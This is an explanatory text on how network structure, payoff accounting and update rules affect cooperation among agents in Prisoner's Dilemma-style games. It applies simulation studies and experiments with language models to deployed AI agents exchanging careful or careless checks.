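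The hubs' starting strategies can affect how many agents end up cooperating. *Evolution of cooperation in networks with well-connected cooperators* (2019) simulated populations in which well-connected agents started as cooperators, instead of assigning cooperation at random. This raised the final share of cooperators on Barabási–Albert networks for every payoff tested, but made almost no difference on random graphs, where no agent has exceptionally many links. An operator who can make only a few agents careful should therefore begin with the hubs, as long as other agents copy them.

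### Links between hubs

Unequal degrees alone don't explain the results on Barabási–Albert networks. The way these networks grow also creates a correlation in the links, because the hubs are the oldest agents and so are often linked to one another.

Santos and colleagues removed this correlation by repeatedly choosing two links and swapping their ends, which gave every agent new neighbours but kept its degree the same. Cooperation was weaker on these networks (the shuffled networks in the table above).

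*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma game in Random Scale-Free Graphs* (Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2009) reports that in some runs on shuffled networks of 4,000 agents, the permanent cooperators split into several groups, which had less internal support and more contact with defectors. Permanent cooperators were rarer on the shuffled networks than on Barabási–Albert networks, or even on random graphs with fairly equal degrees. For T between 1.2 and 1.9, agents that kept switching strategies provided most of the cooperation. Cooperation still survived stronger temptations than on the random graphs, so unequal degrees help even without the correlation.

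#### When hubs are far apart

Li and colleagues tested a more extreme case, a "structured" scale-free network. Each new agent links only to a small set of active agents, one of which then becomes inactive and gets no more links. The resulting network has the same degree distribution as a Barabási–Albert network but forms a long chain. The shortest path between two agents with more than 50 links each passed through over 100 other agents on average, compared with slightly more than one on a Barabási–Albert network.

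At T = 2 and an average degree of four, this network had half as much cooperation as the Barabási–Albert network. At an average degree of eight, it had none, while cooperation in the Barabási–Albert network stayed at 40%.

The earlier example shows why if the direct link between the two hubs is replaced by an intermediate agent linked to both. When the intermediate agent cooperates, it earns 1 from the cooperating hub, and the defecting hub earns 1.5 from it. None of the defecting hub's neighbours earns more than it does, so it never stops defecting. The cooperating hub may earn 20, but the defecting hub can't copy it because the two are no longer directly linked.

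Wu, Li and colleagues (2013), in *The different cooperative behaviors on a kind of scale-free networks*, compared scale-free networks with identical degree sequences and also concluded that direct links between highly connected agents are crucial. *Making new connections towards cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma game* (2008) studied a model in which successful players gain new links. It similarly found that when the neighbourhoods of influential players overlapped too little, influential defectors survived because they had no contact with stronger cooperators.

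#### When hubs have too many links to one another

More links between hubs do not always increase cooperation. Nath, Sinha and Roy (2021), in *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation*, started with Barabási–Albert networks of 1,024 agents and an average degree of four. They swapped links to produce many networks in which each agent kept its original degree, then ran the weak Prisoner's Dilemma on each network.

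The study calculated an index for each network by multiplying the degrees (numbers of links) of the two agents at the ends of each link, adding up the products, and dividing by the largest total possible with those degrees. A value near 1 means that hubs link to one another as much as they can, while a low value means that they mostly link to poorly connected agents.

Cooperation was highest when the index was between about 0.35 and 0.45, and much lower near 1, where most hubs were defectors. When the temptation to defect was weak, cooperation also stayed fairly high on networks with a lower index, but when it was stronger, cooperation fell both above and below that range. Nath and colleagues could not produce networks with an index below 0.3, so their results don't cover hubs that are almost completely isolated from one another.

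Hubs clearly matter to cooperation. In one study, cooperation was highest where the ratio of cooperating to defecting hubs was highest, so the study goes too far in concluding that hubs and the links between them may not be what maintains cooperation. But we can't tell from a list of the agents' degrees which strategy the hubs will adopt.

A calculation reconciles these findings. Suppose each hub has H links to other hubs, half of which cooperate, and L leaves that have already copied it. With T = 1.5, a cooperating hub earns L + H/2, and a defecting hub earns 0.75H. The cooperating hub earns more only if L is greater than H/4, so with 20 links to other hubs it needs more than five leaves. If nearly all its links go to other hubs, it has too few leaves, and the hubs behave much like a small well-mixed population. A cooperating hub with no links to other hubs can't convert a defecting hub.

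*Restricted connections among distinguished players support cooperation* (Perc, Szolnoki and Szabó, 2008) found the same trade-off without a scale-free network. The agents all had four neighbours on a square lattice, but a minority were a hundred times as likely as the rest to pass on their strategy. These influential agents could also occasionally pass their strategy to other influential agents far away.

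Cooperation was most common when influential agents were few and rarely in contact with each other. When they made up 12% of the population and tried to influence a distant counterpart 3% of the time, more than half of all agents cooperated at every temptation payoff T from 1 to 2. If contact was too rare, chance events eliminated isolated cooperators before they could convert influential defectors, and if it was too frequent, the population behaved like a well-mixed one. When influential agents made up more than about 14% of the population, they began to share neighbours, so a defector could exploit the followers that a cooperator depended on.

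In this model, the influential agents had no more partners than anyone else, so their only advantage was being copied more. Agents copied strategies from their long-distance contacts but played no games with them. Cooperating hubs may therefore not need to work together, as long as other hubs can copy them.

The ideal number of links between hubs depends on the game and on how often agents copy by mistake, so no single value of Nath and colleagues' index can serve as a target for every deployment. Perc and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which isolating hubs helped cooperation when the temptation to defect was very strong, but reduced it when temptation was moderate and copying was noisy. Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2010) also found that cooperation on scale-free networks rises and falls, like a resonance, as the correlation between neighbours' degrees changes.

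The problem becomes harder when agents play on one network (the interaction graph) and copy strategies on another (the replacement graph). *Degree mixing in multilayer networks impedes the evolution of cooperation* reports simulations of this setup with two scale-free networks. Cooperation fell when hubs tended to link to other hubs in both networks, and also when hubs tended to link to other hubs in one network but to poorly connected agents in the other. An analyst therefore has to count the links between hubs separately in each graph.

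### Clustering around hubs

Clustering measures how often two neighbours of an agent are also linked to each other. In a supply chain, clustering is high if suppliers of the same wholesaler also deal with one another.

Large Barabási–Albert networks have very little clustering. Assenza, Gómez-Gardeñes and Latora (2008), in *Enhancement of cooperation in highly clustered scale-free networks*, used a variant that adds triangles without changing the degree distribution. Their networks had 5,000 agents and clustering between 0 and 0.65. At the highest clustering, nearly all agents cooperated up to T = 2. In networks without clustering, cooperation declined steadily as T rose.

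Triangles help because they give leaves another source of payoff. A leaf linked only to its hub earns nothing if the hub starts defecting, and soon copies it. Two leaves that are also linked to each other still earn 1 each from that link, so they are slower to give up cooperation.

But cooperation also collapsed more suddenly in highly clustered networks, falling from a high level to almost nothing as T rose from 2 to 2.5. These values are outside the usual range of the game, since two agents that took turns exploiting each other would earn more than two cooperators. Without clustering, defectors took over the less connected agents first and the hubs last, and about 5% of agents still cooperated at T = 2.8. With high clustering, defectors took over agents of all degrees at the same time. In a highly clustered deployment, the logs could therefore show high cooperation until a small change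 in payoffs made it collapse.

Clustering doesn't make up for badly placed hubs. Li and colleagues' structured network had very high clustering, about 0.83, but less cooperation than the Barabási–Albert network. In Nath and colleagues' simulations, clustering around cooperating hubs was highest on the networks with the least cooperation. Clustering seems to help among a hub's followers, whose links to each other give them payoffs of their own, rather than among the hubs themselves.

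### Agent networks whose hubs rarely meet

None of these simulations used AI agents, so applying their results to deployed agents is an inference. This caution matters most for networks whose hubs interact mainly with poorly connected agents, as they did on Moltbook. The high levels of cooperation on Barabási–Albert networks are a poor guide to how much agents will cooperate on such a network, even if its degree distribution follows the same power law.

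Suppose the forty firms consist of five wholesalers, each with seven suppliers that deal with no one else. The wholesalers' agents have no links to one another, and suppliers copy the wholesaler they serve if it earns more. Three wholesalers and most of their suppliers start careful, while the other two wholesalers start careless. In the model, the first three groups become fully careful and the other two fully careless. That leaves 24 of the 40 agents careful, but this 60% comes from the wholesalers' starting strategies. If all five wholesalers had started careless, the same graph would have ended with no cooperation.

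Changing only a careless wholesaler's settings is not enough either. With b = 3 and c = 1, a careful wholesaler with n careful suppliers earns 3n − 7, while a careless supplier earns 3 from it, so the wholesaler earns more only if n is at least 4. Unless its owner also persuaded four of the seven suppliers to switch at the same time, the wholesaler's agent would soon have a reason to become careless again.

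Letting the wholesalers' owners compare results could help, as occasional long-distance contacts did in Perc and colleagues' model. The owner of a careless agent would then see that careful wholesalers earn more. But the owner would also have to know that the gain depends on both the wholesaler's settings and having careful suppliers. Copying the settings alone would fail for the reason given above.

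Nath and colleagues found good cooperation on networks with few links between hubs as long as the temptation payoff, T, was only slightly above 1. If a careful check takes an agent almost no effort and helps its partner a lot, isolated hubs may not hinder cooperation much.

An analyst who simulates a deployment's actual graph can also run the game on shuffled versions in which every agent keeps the same number of links. A large difference in the results shows that it matters which agents are linked, as well as how many links each has. The analyst should also vary the hubs' starting strategies and record how often each outcome occurs. Only tests of the agents themselves can show whether a language model in a hub position would copy a more successful partner at all.

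## Check the payoffs and how they are counted

The simulations of hubs assume particular payoffs and a particular way of adding them up. Before relying on these simulations, an analyst has to estimate the payoffs in a real exchange and find out which numbers the agents' owners compare.

### Is the exchange a Prisoner's Dilemma?

The wholesaler's agent and the carrier's agent check facts about each other's shipments. The figures here are illustrative. A careful check uses 40,000 more tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes and its owner pays for) than a quick answer. At $5 per million tokens, the cost c is 20 cents. Without a careful check, one exchange in fifty leads to a faulty delivery that costs the partner $30. If the check prevents this, the benefit b averages $30/50, or 60 cents, per exchange.

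If we measure every outcome against the one in which both agents are careless, then P = 0. Two careful agents get 60 − 20 = 40 cents each. A careless agent with a careful partner gets 60 cents, and its partner loses 20. Since T > R > P > S, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma with b/c = 3, the same careful check as in the earlier examples.

The test comes down to two differences. T − R is what an agent gains by turning careless when its partner is careful, and P − S is what it gains when its partner is careless. If both are positive and R is above P, the exchange is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Small changes in the arrangement can reverse either sign (payoffs in cents):

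| Arrangement | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent checks the other's shipment | 60 | 40 | 0 | −20 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Both need the same shipment checked and can split the work | 60 | 50 | 0 | 40 | Snowdrift |
| The checks work properly only if both agents do them | 10 | 40 | 0 | −20 | Stag Hunt |
| Each checks the other's shipment, and a careless agent's owner refunds half the damage | 30 | 40 | 0 | 10 | No dilemma |

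The names follow the payoff orders for the standard social dilemmas in *Coevolutionary games* (Perc and Szolnoki, 2009). In the last row, carelessness saves 20 cents in computing but costs 30 cents in refunds, so care is more profitable whatever the partner does. Any refund above a third of the damage (c/b) has this effect. If the firms can agree on such a clause and enforce it, they don't need network structure to sustain cooperation.

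The estimate of b is usually the weak point, because it depends on rare failures. An analyst would expect only four faulty deliveries in 200 exchanges with quick answers, too few to estimate the rate reliably. The cost of each fault matters just as much. If each fault cost $8 instead of $30, b would be 16 cents, which is less than the check costs. Two careful agents would then do worse than two careless ones, and the firms would have no reason to want more checking.

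### Why the weak game flatters cooperation

The weak Prisoner's Dilemma sets S equal to P. In the example, that would remove the 20 cents that a careful agent loses to each careless partner.

This matters most for hubs. A careful agent earns an average of 60q − 20 cents per link, where q is the share of its partners that are careful. More links raise its total only if q is above c/b, which is one third here. In the weak game, more links never lower its total, so a careful hub almost always looks successful.

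Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, place the weak game almost on the border with the Snowdrift game and report results for games further from that border. Like Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, they varied both S and T with 10,000 agents, and they used the same copying rule as the 2005 simulations. They tested three kinds of network with an average of eight links per agent: one with equal degrees, one with mildly unequal degrees, and a Barabási–Albert network.

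Unequal degrees raised cooperation a great deal in the Snowdrift game but much less in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The gain in the Snowdrift game also held under different copying rules, while the gain in the Prisoner's Dilemma depended on the rule. In that game, when agents always copied their best-earning neighbour, cooperation was highest on the network with mildly unequal degrees, not on the one with big hubs.

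Roca and colleagues argue that a cooperating hub has a secure advantage only if it earns something from every neighbour, including defectors, which requires S > 0.

A small change in payoffs can turn near-universal cooperation into universal defection. The textbook chapter *Other ways of computing payoffs and other decision rules* describes simulations of 10,000 agents on a Barabási–Albert network with about four links each. With T = 1.1875 and S = −0.1875, nearly all the agents ended up cooperating. With T = 1.375 and S = −0.375, they all defected within a few hundred rounds. Both are donation games, with b/c at about 6.3 and 3.7. Li, Wu and colleagues found full cooperation up to T = 1.4 in the weak game (S = 0), so the collapse at T = 1.375 was due to the loss that exploited cooperators take.

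Even in the milder game, cooperation ended up very low when only a fifth of the agents, instead of half, started as cooperators. The careful check, with b/c = 3, is harsher than both games, so hubs would probably not sustain cooperation even on a Barabási–Albert network.

### Adding up or averaging

An agent's accumulated payoff is the sum of its earnings over all its links. Its averaged payoff is that sum divided by the number of links. If all agents have the same number of links, both measures rank them the same way, but in a network with hubs the choice between them can decide the outcome.

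Suppose a careful hub is linked to 19 careful agents and one careless agent, which has no other links. In the weak game with T = 1.5, the hub's total payoff is 19 and the careless agent's is 1.5, so the hub has no reason to change if agents compare totals. But the hub's average payoff per partner is 0.95, while the careless agent's is still 1.5, so the hub has a reason to copy the careless agent if agents compare averages.

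Santos and Pacheco themselves pointed out in 2006, in a passage the textbook chapter quotes, that dividing payoffs by the number of interactions affects their results. In the chapter's mild game, switching from total to average payoffs quickly reduced cooperation to very low levels. When each agent played just one randomly chosen neighbour per round, everyone defected almost immediately.

Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, studied the cases in between. An agent with total payoff P and k links was judged on

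αP + (1 − α)P/k,

so α = 1 means totals and α = 0 means averages. They ran the weak game on Barabási–Albert networks with four links per agent on average, and for the main comparison used 10,000 agents and 30 separately grown networks. As α fell, cooperation declined steadily from the high levels of the 2005 simulations, and with pure averages it practically died out above T = 1.2, much as on regular graphs.

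At T = 1.5, most of the largest hubs still cooperated when α was close to zero, although cooperation elsewhere had already declined. This may be because, as in the example above, the careful hub overtakes its careless partner once the total has a weight of just over 3%. Strategies spread from well-connected agents to poorly connected ones at every α above zero, and in the opposite direction at zero. But hubs changed strategy far more often at low α, so they could not spread cooperation reliably. An analyst who finds careful hubs in the logs should therefore also check how long they have been careful.

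#### When a hub can't serve all its partners

Xie, Shi and Lin (2017), in *Impact of interaction style and degree on the evolution of cooperation*, object that averaging payoffs removes too much of the advantage of being well connected, because some people do gain from having many contacts. They prefer to add up payoffs but limit how many partners an agent can play in one round. They simulated Barabási–Albert networks of 1,000 and 10,000 agents, with limits from 4 to 32 partners.

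Cooperation increased with the limit. At a limit of four, the unequal network had much less cooperation than a ring where every agent had four links. The pattern was the same with S = −0.1. Cooperation also depended on how the busy agents chose partners. With T = 1.7 and a limit of 16, all the well-connected agents cooperated if agents picked partners at random, but many defected if agents preferred well-connected partners.

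Deployed agents often have limits of this kind, such as a cap on requests per hour. A wholesaler's agent with twenty links is a hub in the network, but if it can handle only four exchanges in each period, it can't earn payoffs from all twenty links in that period.

### A cost on every link

Totals also change unevenly when the same amount h is subtracted from all four payoffs. Each pairwise game stays the same, because T − R and P − S don't change, but an agent with k links loses kh, so a hub loses more than a leaf.

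Here is a careful hub with 20 partners, 12 of them careful, next to a careless leaf whose only link is to that hub. The game is again the weak one with T = 1.5:

| Subtracted from every payoff | Hub's total | Leaf's total | Hub's average | Leaf's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

The averages always differ by 0.9. The order of the totals reverses at h = 0.55, and above that value the hub has a reason to copy the leaf.

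Masuda, in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, treated h as the cost of taking part in an interaction. He compared Barabási–Albert networks with random graphs in which everyone had eight neighbours. Both had 5,000 agents and the same average degree, and each run lasted 5,000 rounds. On the regular graphs h made no difference. On the networks with hubs, he found three ranges:

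- Below h = 0.24, hubs earned more than leaves and spread cooperation, as in the earlier simulations.
- From 0.24 to about 2, leaves earned more and hubs copied them. At h = 0.3 the networks with hubs had more cooperation than the regular graphs only for T up to 1.4, and at h = 0.6 only up to 1.1. At h = 1 the advantage was gone.
- Above about 2, the share of cooperators stayed near its starting value of one half, whatever T was.

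The apparent benefit to cooperation in the last result comes from slow change. Leaves with few neighbours kept their initial strategies for a long time, in some cases more than 300,000 rounds, and Masuda expects cooperation to fall eventually. Short logs from such a network would show steady cooperation but not the eventual decline.

Masuda found the same general pattern in the donation game. In the textbook chapter's mild game, also a donation game, subtracting 0.25 from every payoff was enough to reduce cooperation significantly.

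### Which count fits AI agents

A model should count payoffs the way owners do when they decide whose settings to copy. If an agent earns a fee for each completed task and owners compare total income, the model should add payoffs. If owners compare the share of tasks each agent does correctly, as on a leaderboard, it should average them. Token charges and waiting time arise in every exchange, so they act as a cost per link as long as each link carries about the same traffic. A flat monthly fee does not act as a cost per link, because it lowers every agent's total by the same amount.

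Setting P to zero in the table of games did not affect which game was identified, but the analyst needs the real figure when totals count. Suppose an exchange earns each owner $1 before any damage. Two careless agents then make 40 cents each, and having more partners is an advantage. If the exchange earns nothing before damage, each loses 60 cents. Mutual care is worth 40 cents more than mutual carelessness, so the loss gives h = 60/40 = 1.5, well inside the range where Masuda's hubs no longer helped. To bring h down to his limit of 0.24, the exchange would have to earn each owner about 50 cents before damage. That is only a rough guide, because he measured the limit in the weak game.

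The forty firms seem more likely to compare average payoffs per partner than totals. If an owner sees a wholesaler's agent earning five times as much as the owner's agent, but knows it has five times as many partners, the owner has little reason to credit the wholesaler's settings. Averaging removes most of hubs' benefit to cooperation. Totals are more plausible where nobody adjusts for the number of partners, for example if an automated process copies the settings of whichever agent earned the most money.

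### The size of the numbers

Language models sometimes play differently when every payoff is multiplied by the same positive number, even though this should change nothing about the game. For example, writing $0.60 as 60 cents multiplies the number by 100, but a player who cares only about the money has the same best choice either way.

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 ten-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of five commercial models played against a copy of itself. The prompts described the payoffs as penalties: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 6 each for mutual defection, and 0 for a defector whose cooperating partner got 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by one of ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, wrote the prompts in five languages, and told each agent that it was either cooperative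 or selfish.

The table gives each model's lowest and highest cooperation rate across the ten factors. The last two columns show how many percentage points more a model cooperated when told to be cooperative than when told to be selfish:

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Effect of "cooperative", no penalty above 1 | Effect of "cooperative", larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
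| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

Grok mostly defected when the numbers were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were ordinary sizes, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative as the numbers grew. Because the models moved in different directions, the average over all five varied by only 15 points. Four of the five models were most sensitive to this change in size in English.

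The negative numbers in the table are strange because they mean that models cooperated more when told to be selfish. Models could produce this pattern if they mistook the penalties for rewards, since the option that counts as cooperation would then earn a model more whatever its partner did, and a selfish agent would choose it. The Arabic and Chinese prompts even told the models to maximise a reward. Han and colleagues confirmed that they had scored the options correctly, but this doesn't show that the models understood the dilemma. They suggest several other possible causes, including the way models represent small decimals, but can't tell them apart with their design.

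In evolutionary theory, the size of payoffs can matter when members of a finite population copy each other with some randomness, because larger payoff differences make copying less random. Han and colleagues calculated that unconditional defection should then become more common as payoffs grow, and found this in all 80 settings they tried. In the pooled results from language models, unconditional defection became less common as payoffs grew. Multiplying the payoffs can therefore make individual agents less likely to defect unconditionally, even as copying between their owners makes unconditional defection more common.

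These were short games between identical models with no network, and deployed agents are rarely given such clear payoffs. But an operator who puts costs and benefits into an agent's instructions has to choose a unit. The payoffs of the careful check are all below 1 in dollars, while its costs and benefits are all at least 1 in cents. For a model like Grok, the choice of unit might affect cooperation more than the network does, so the analyst should estimate the payoffs in money and then test the agents with the numbers written exactly as they will appear in deployment.

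## Identify how agents change strategy

Cooperation can spread under one update rule and die out under another, even when the network and payoffs are the same. The analyst therefore has to find out what makes an agent's strategy change and which agents' results influence that change.

### The rules

In the formulas below, W is an agent's payoff, i is the agent that may change and j is one of its neighbours.

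The simplest rule is the one Nowak and May used on their lattice, copying the best earner nearby. It leaves nothing to chance.

Santos and Pacheco's hub simulations used proportional imitation, in which an agent copies a random neighbour with probability proportional to how much more that neighbour earned. An agent never copies a neighbour that earned less.

Under the Fermi rule it sometimes does. The agent again picks one neighbour at random, but copies it with probability

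p = 1/(1 + exp(−β(W_j − W_i))).

The number β sets how strongly payoffs affect whether an agent copies its neighbour, and 1/β is the noise. If the neighbour earned 2 more than the agent, the agent copies it 88% of the time with β = 1 but only 55% of the time with β = 0.1. If the neighbour earned 2 less, the figures are 12% and 45%. Measuring payoffs in cents instead of dollars has the same effect as making β a hundred times larger.

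Three other rules give each agent a score F = 1 + wW, where w is small under weak selection:

- In death-birth updating, a random agent gives up its strategy and takes neighbour j's with probability F_j divided by the sum of its neighbours' scores.
- In imitation updating, the agent adds its own score to that sum, so it may keep its strategy.
- In birth-death updating, an agent is more likely to spread its strategy the higher its score is compared with the whole population's. A randomly chosen neighbour then takes that strategy.

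The names come from biology, but Nowak and colleagues note that death-birth can also describe social learning. Authors use the names differently. For example, Roca and colleagues apply "death-birth" to a rule that counts the agent's own payoff, so comparing formulas is safer than comparing names.

Under best response, an agent works out which action would earn the most against its neighbours' current actions and, with some probability, switches to it, without copying anyone. In the donation game, an agent with k links always gains kc by defecting, so best response leads to defection on any graph.

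In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from its own rewards. A simple version keeps an estimate Q for each action and, after trying an action and receiving reward r, updates it:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q),

where α is the learning rate. The agent usually picks the action with the higher estimate and occasionally tries the other. If its partners don't react to what it does, the estimate for defection ends up higher by kc, and the agent learns to defect. The training methods for language models are more complicated, but they also make well-rewarded behaviour more frequent. The result can differ if partners react and the agent can take their past actions into account.

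### One border under eight rules

A small example shows how much the outcome depends on the rule. Agents stand in a ring, and each plays the careful check with its two neighbours, where b = 3 and c = 1. A long run of careful agents meets a long run of careless ones. The careful agent at the border earns 1, and the careless agent next to it earns 3. Farther from the border, careful agents earn 4 and careless agents earn 0.

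The table shows the share of border moves that favour the careful agents. For the rules that use scores, w is 0.1.

| Rule | Moves in favour of careful agents |
|---|---|
| Copy the best | The border never moves |
| Proportional imitation | 0% |
| Fermi, β = 0.1 | 45% |
| Death-birth | 52% |
| Imitation, own score included | 49% |
| Birth-death | 46% |
| Best response | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, partners don't react | 0% in the long run |

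Only death-birth favours the careful agents. The careless agent at the border scores 3 by exploiting its careful neighbour, but its own score doesn't count when it updates. It chooses between that neighbour, with 1, and a careless one, with 0. The careful agent at the border chooses between a careful neighbour with 4 and a careless one with 3, so the careful neighbour has the higher score in both cases. Under imitation, the exploiter's 3 also counts in favour of staying careless, which is enough to reverse the result. Birth-death also favours the careless agents, because it compares the exploiter's 3 with its victim's 1.

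The same differences appear on larger regular graphs. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* (Cassese, 2018) reports that, under weak selection, death-birth favours cooperation when b/c exceeds k, imitation favours it when b/c exceeds k + 2, and birth-death never favours it. On the ring, k is 2, so the ratio of 3 in the careful check is high enough for death-birth but too low for imitation.

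The Fermi rule, under which agents compare themselves with one neighbour at a time, can be grouped with birth-death updating here. Under weak selection, Roca and colleagues' formula for the effect of a regular graph is the same as Cassese's for birth-death, and this effect works against cooperators in every Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Where payoffs enter

Death-birth and birth-death differ only in the order of two events, yet cooperation depends on which one agents follow. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) helps explain why by comparing four rules. In two of them, the first agent is chosen at random, and payoffs then decide which neighbour passes its strategy to that agent or adopts that agent's strategy. Both rules can favour cooperation, with an "effective degree" in place of k. The other two rules, in which payoffs decide which agent is chosen first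 from the whole population and the neighbour is random, never favour cooperation.

A cooperator helps its neighbours, but if it also competes with them to spread its strategy, the competition cancels the advantage of living among other cooperators (Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues, 2013, *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*). Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016) found in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* that birth-death updating, in which neighbours compete this way, never favours cooperation, no matter how many cooperators there are at the start or where they are placed.

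Real populations are unlikely to follow one order strictly. Zukewich and colleagues therefore mixed the rules, using death-birth with probability δ at each step and birth-death otherwise. Only pure birth-death gave a qualitatively different outcome, so they suggest that results based on it may not be robust. However, cooperation still needs a higher benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) when death-birth steps are rarer. For the donation game on a large regular graph under weak selection, the condition is b/c > k/δ, where k is the number of partners each agent has. With four partners each, the ratio must be above 8 if half the steps are death-birth, and above 40 if one in ten is.

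An operator who runs a whole network can accidentally set up a rule that does not favour cooperation. A platform might regularly remove agents from anywhere in the network, with poor performers more likely to be removed, and fill each vacant place with a copy of a random neighbour's settings. This resembles one of the two rules under which Allen and colleagues found that cooperation is never favoured. If the platform instead removed agents at random and copied the more successful neighbours, it would be using the death-birth rule.

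### Reversals on larger networks

Results under weak selection don't carry over directly to agents that respond strongly to payoffs. Roca and colleagues simulated both cases and found that the rule agents used to change strategy could reverse a network's apparent effect on cooperation.

Two well-known papers seemed to contradict each other on whether a lattice helps cooperation, but their players changed strategy by different rules. Nowak and May, whose players copied the best neighbour, reported that a lattice helped cooperation in the weak Prisoner's Dilemma. In 2004 Hauert and Doebeli, whose players used proportional imitation, found that it often reduced cooperation in the Snowdrift game, although that game is more favourable to cooperators. Roca and colleagues ran both games under both rules on a lattice where each player had eight neighbours. When players copied the best neighbour,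 the lattice helped cooperation up to a T of about 1.7 in either game. With proportional imitation, it helped only up to about 1.15.

In Prisoner's Dilemma games where exploited cooperators lose something, regular networks made almost no difference to cooperation under proportional imitation, but copying the highest-earning neighbour substantially increased cooperation on lattices with many triangles. An analyst who uses Nowak and May's clusters to predict what forty firms will do therefore assumes that every owner surveys all its partners and always copies the top earner.

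When agents used best response, results on random networks, lattices and Barabási–Albert networks with four or eight links per agent were close to those of a well-mixed population. The one clear exception was the Stag Hunt on lattices. The effects of both lattices and hubs also shrank as Roca and colleagues increased noise by lowering β in the Fermi rule from 10 to 0.01.

Switching from simultaneous to one-at-a-time updating changed the results much less. With proportional imitation, the results were virtually identical. When agents copied the best, the important differences were mostly in a small range of Snowdrift games.

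### How an AI agent's strategy changes

An AI agent's behaviour can change in at least four ways, and only some of them resemble the rules above:

| What happens | Nearest rule | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reacts to earlier exchanges in its context | Best response | It may reciprocate instead, and can treat each partner differently |
| The operator edits the prompt | Imitation or Fermi | The operator can write something new or borrow from an agent with no link |
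| The operator retrains the agent on its results | Reinforcement learning | One training run may change many agents |
| The operator replaces the model | Death-birth, if the old model goes for reasons unrelated to its results | The new model usually comes from a vendor, not a neighbour |

The context is the text a language model receives as input when it acts, such as instructions and a record of earlier exchanges. An agent that responds to carelessness with carelessness hasn't necessarily changed its strategy, because it may have been following the strategy "do what my partner did last time" from the beginning. None of the copying rules describes this behavior, since the agent isn't copying another agent's strategy.

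Prompt edits come closest to the theory. An owner who sees a partner's agent doing better can copy that agent's settings, if they are available, but will normally consider their own agent's results too, so k + 2 is a more realistic requirement than k. *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* points out that death-birth and imitation both assume an agent can see all its neighbours' payoffs, while pairwise comparison needs only one neighbour's. A firm that knows only one partner's results is closer to the pairwise Fermi rule, under which a regular graph doesn't help cooperation when selection is weak. If the owner instead calculates which strategy would have the highest payoff and writes it into the prompt, the rule is best response.

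Retraining an agent on its own score pushes it towards whatever strategy earns the most against its current partners. The greedy behaviour in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* arose this way.

Replacing a model resembles death-birth updating if a vendor retires the old version on a fixed date and the owner chooses the successor from among its partners' strategies, with probability proportional to their success. Owners who choose from a public ranking don't meet the second condition.

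In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) treat the breaks between generations as moments when users switch agents, or when providers change the prompts or base models of agents that do badly. They acknowledge that real changes would not happen all at once. Only a deployment's own change records can show how often operators make each kind of change and whom they copy.

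Death-birth, the rule theorists favour, is probably wrong for the forty firms because it requires owners to disregard their own agent's results when replacing it, and few would. An analyst who doesn't know which rule the firms follow should simulate death-birth, imitation and Fermi, and rely on the network to sustain cooperation only if cooperation survives under all three.

### Do language models adapt to payoffs?

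Best response would be a good description if language models adjusted their play to whatever pays. Recent evidence suggests that many don't.

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (October 2026), Huynh, Pham and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five commercial models. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and everyone sees what the others gave. If the pool reaches 120, players keep whatever they have left. If it doesn't, they lose everything with probability p. An equal split of the target is 20 units each, so reaching it is worthwhile for the group only when p is above one half.

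At p = 0 there is no loss to prevent, so a contribution costs the player money and helps nobody. Four of the five models still contributed when playing with copies of themselves. Three gave about the equal share, and Grok 4.20 gave far more. The models other than Grok gave almost the same amount at low risk as at high risk.

The original prompt never told players what their goal was. Huynh and colleagues therefore also tried a neutral wording, and then added a statement that only the player's own final cash payoff mattered. The average contributions per player were:

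| Model | No risk, no goal stated | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Stating the goal stopped most of the pointless giving, but only GPT-5.6 Luna went from giving little at low risk to giving the equal share at high risk. Whether a model knew the better-paying plan doesn't fully explain how much it gave. When asked separately during games with the original prompt, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly identified that plan and changed their answer as the risk rose, but their contributions barely changed. A very cautious player might pay 20 units to avoid a 10% risk of losing everything, so the results at zero risk are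 the clearest evidence of pointless giving.

Each model also played alongside five scripted players. Only 186 of these 1,000 games were played perfectly, and in all of them the perfect play was to give an equal share. When the scripted players gave nothing, no contribution could rescue the pool. Once the history made that certain, Claude, Gemini and GPT gave almost nothing, but Qwen gave another 12.1 units on average and Grok another 11.1. Some of the waste in other games may come from arithmetic errors, because players had to add up the pool themselves.

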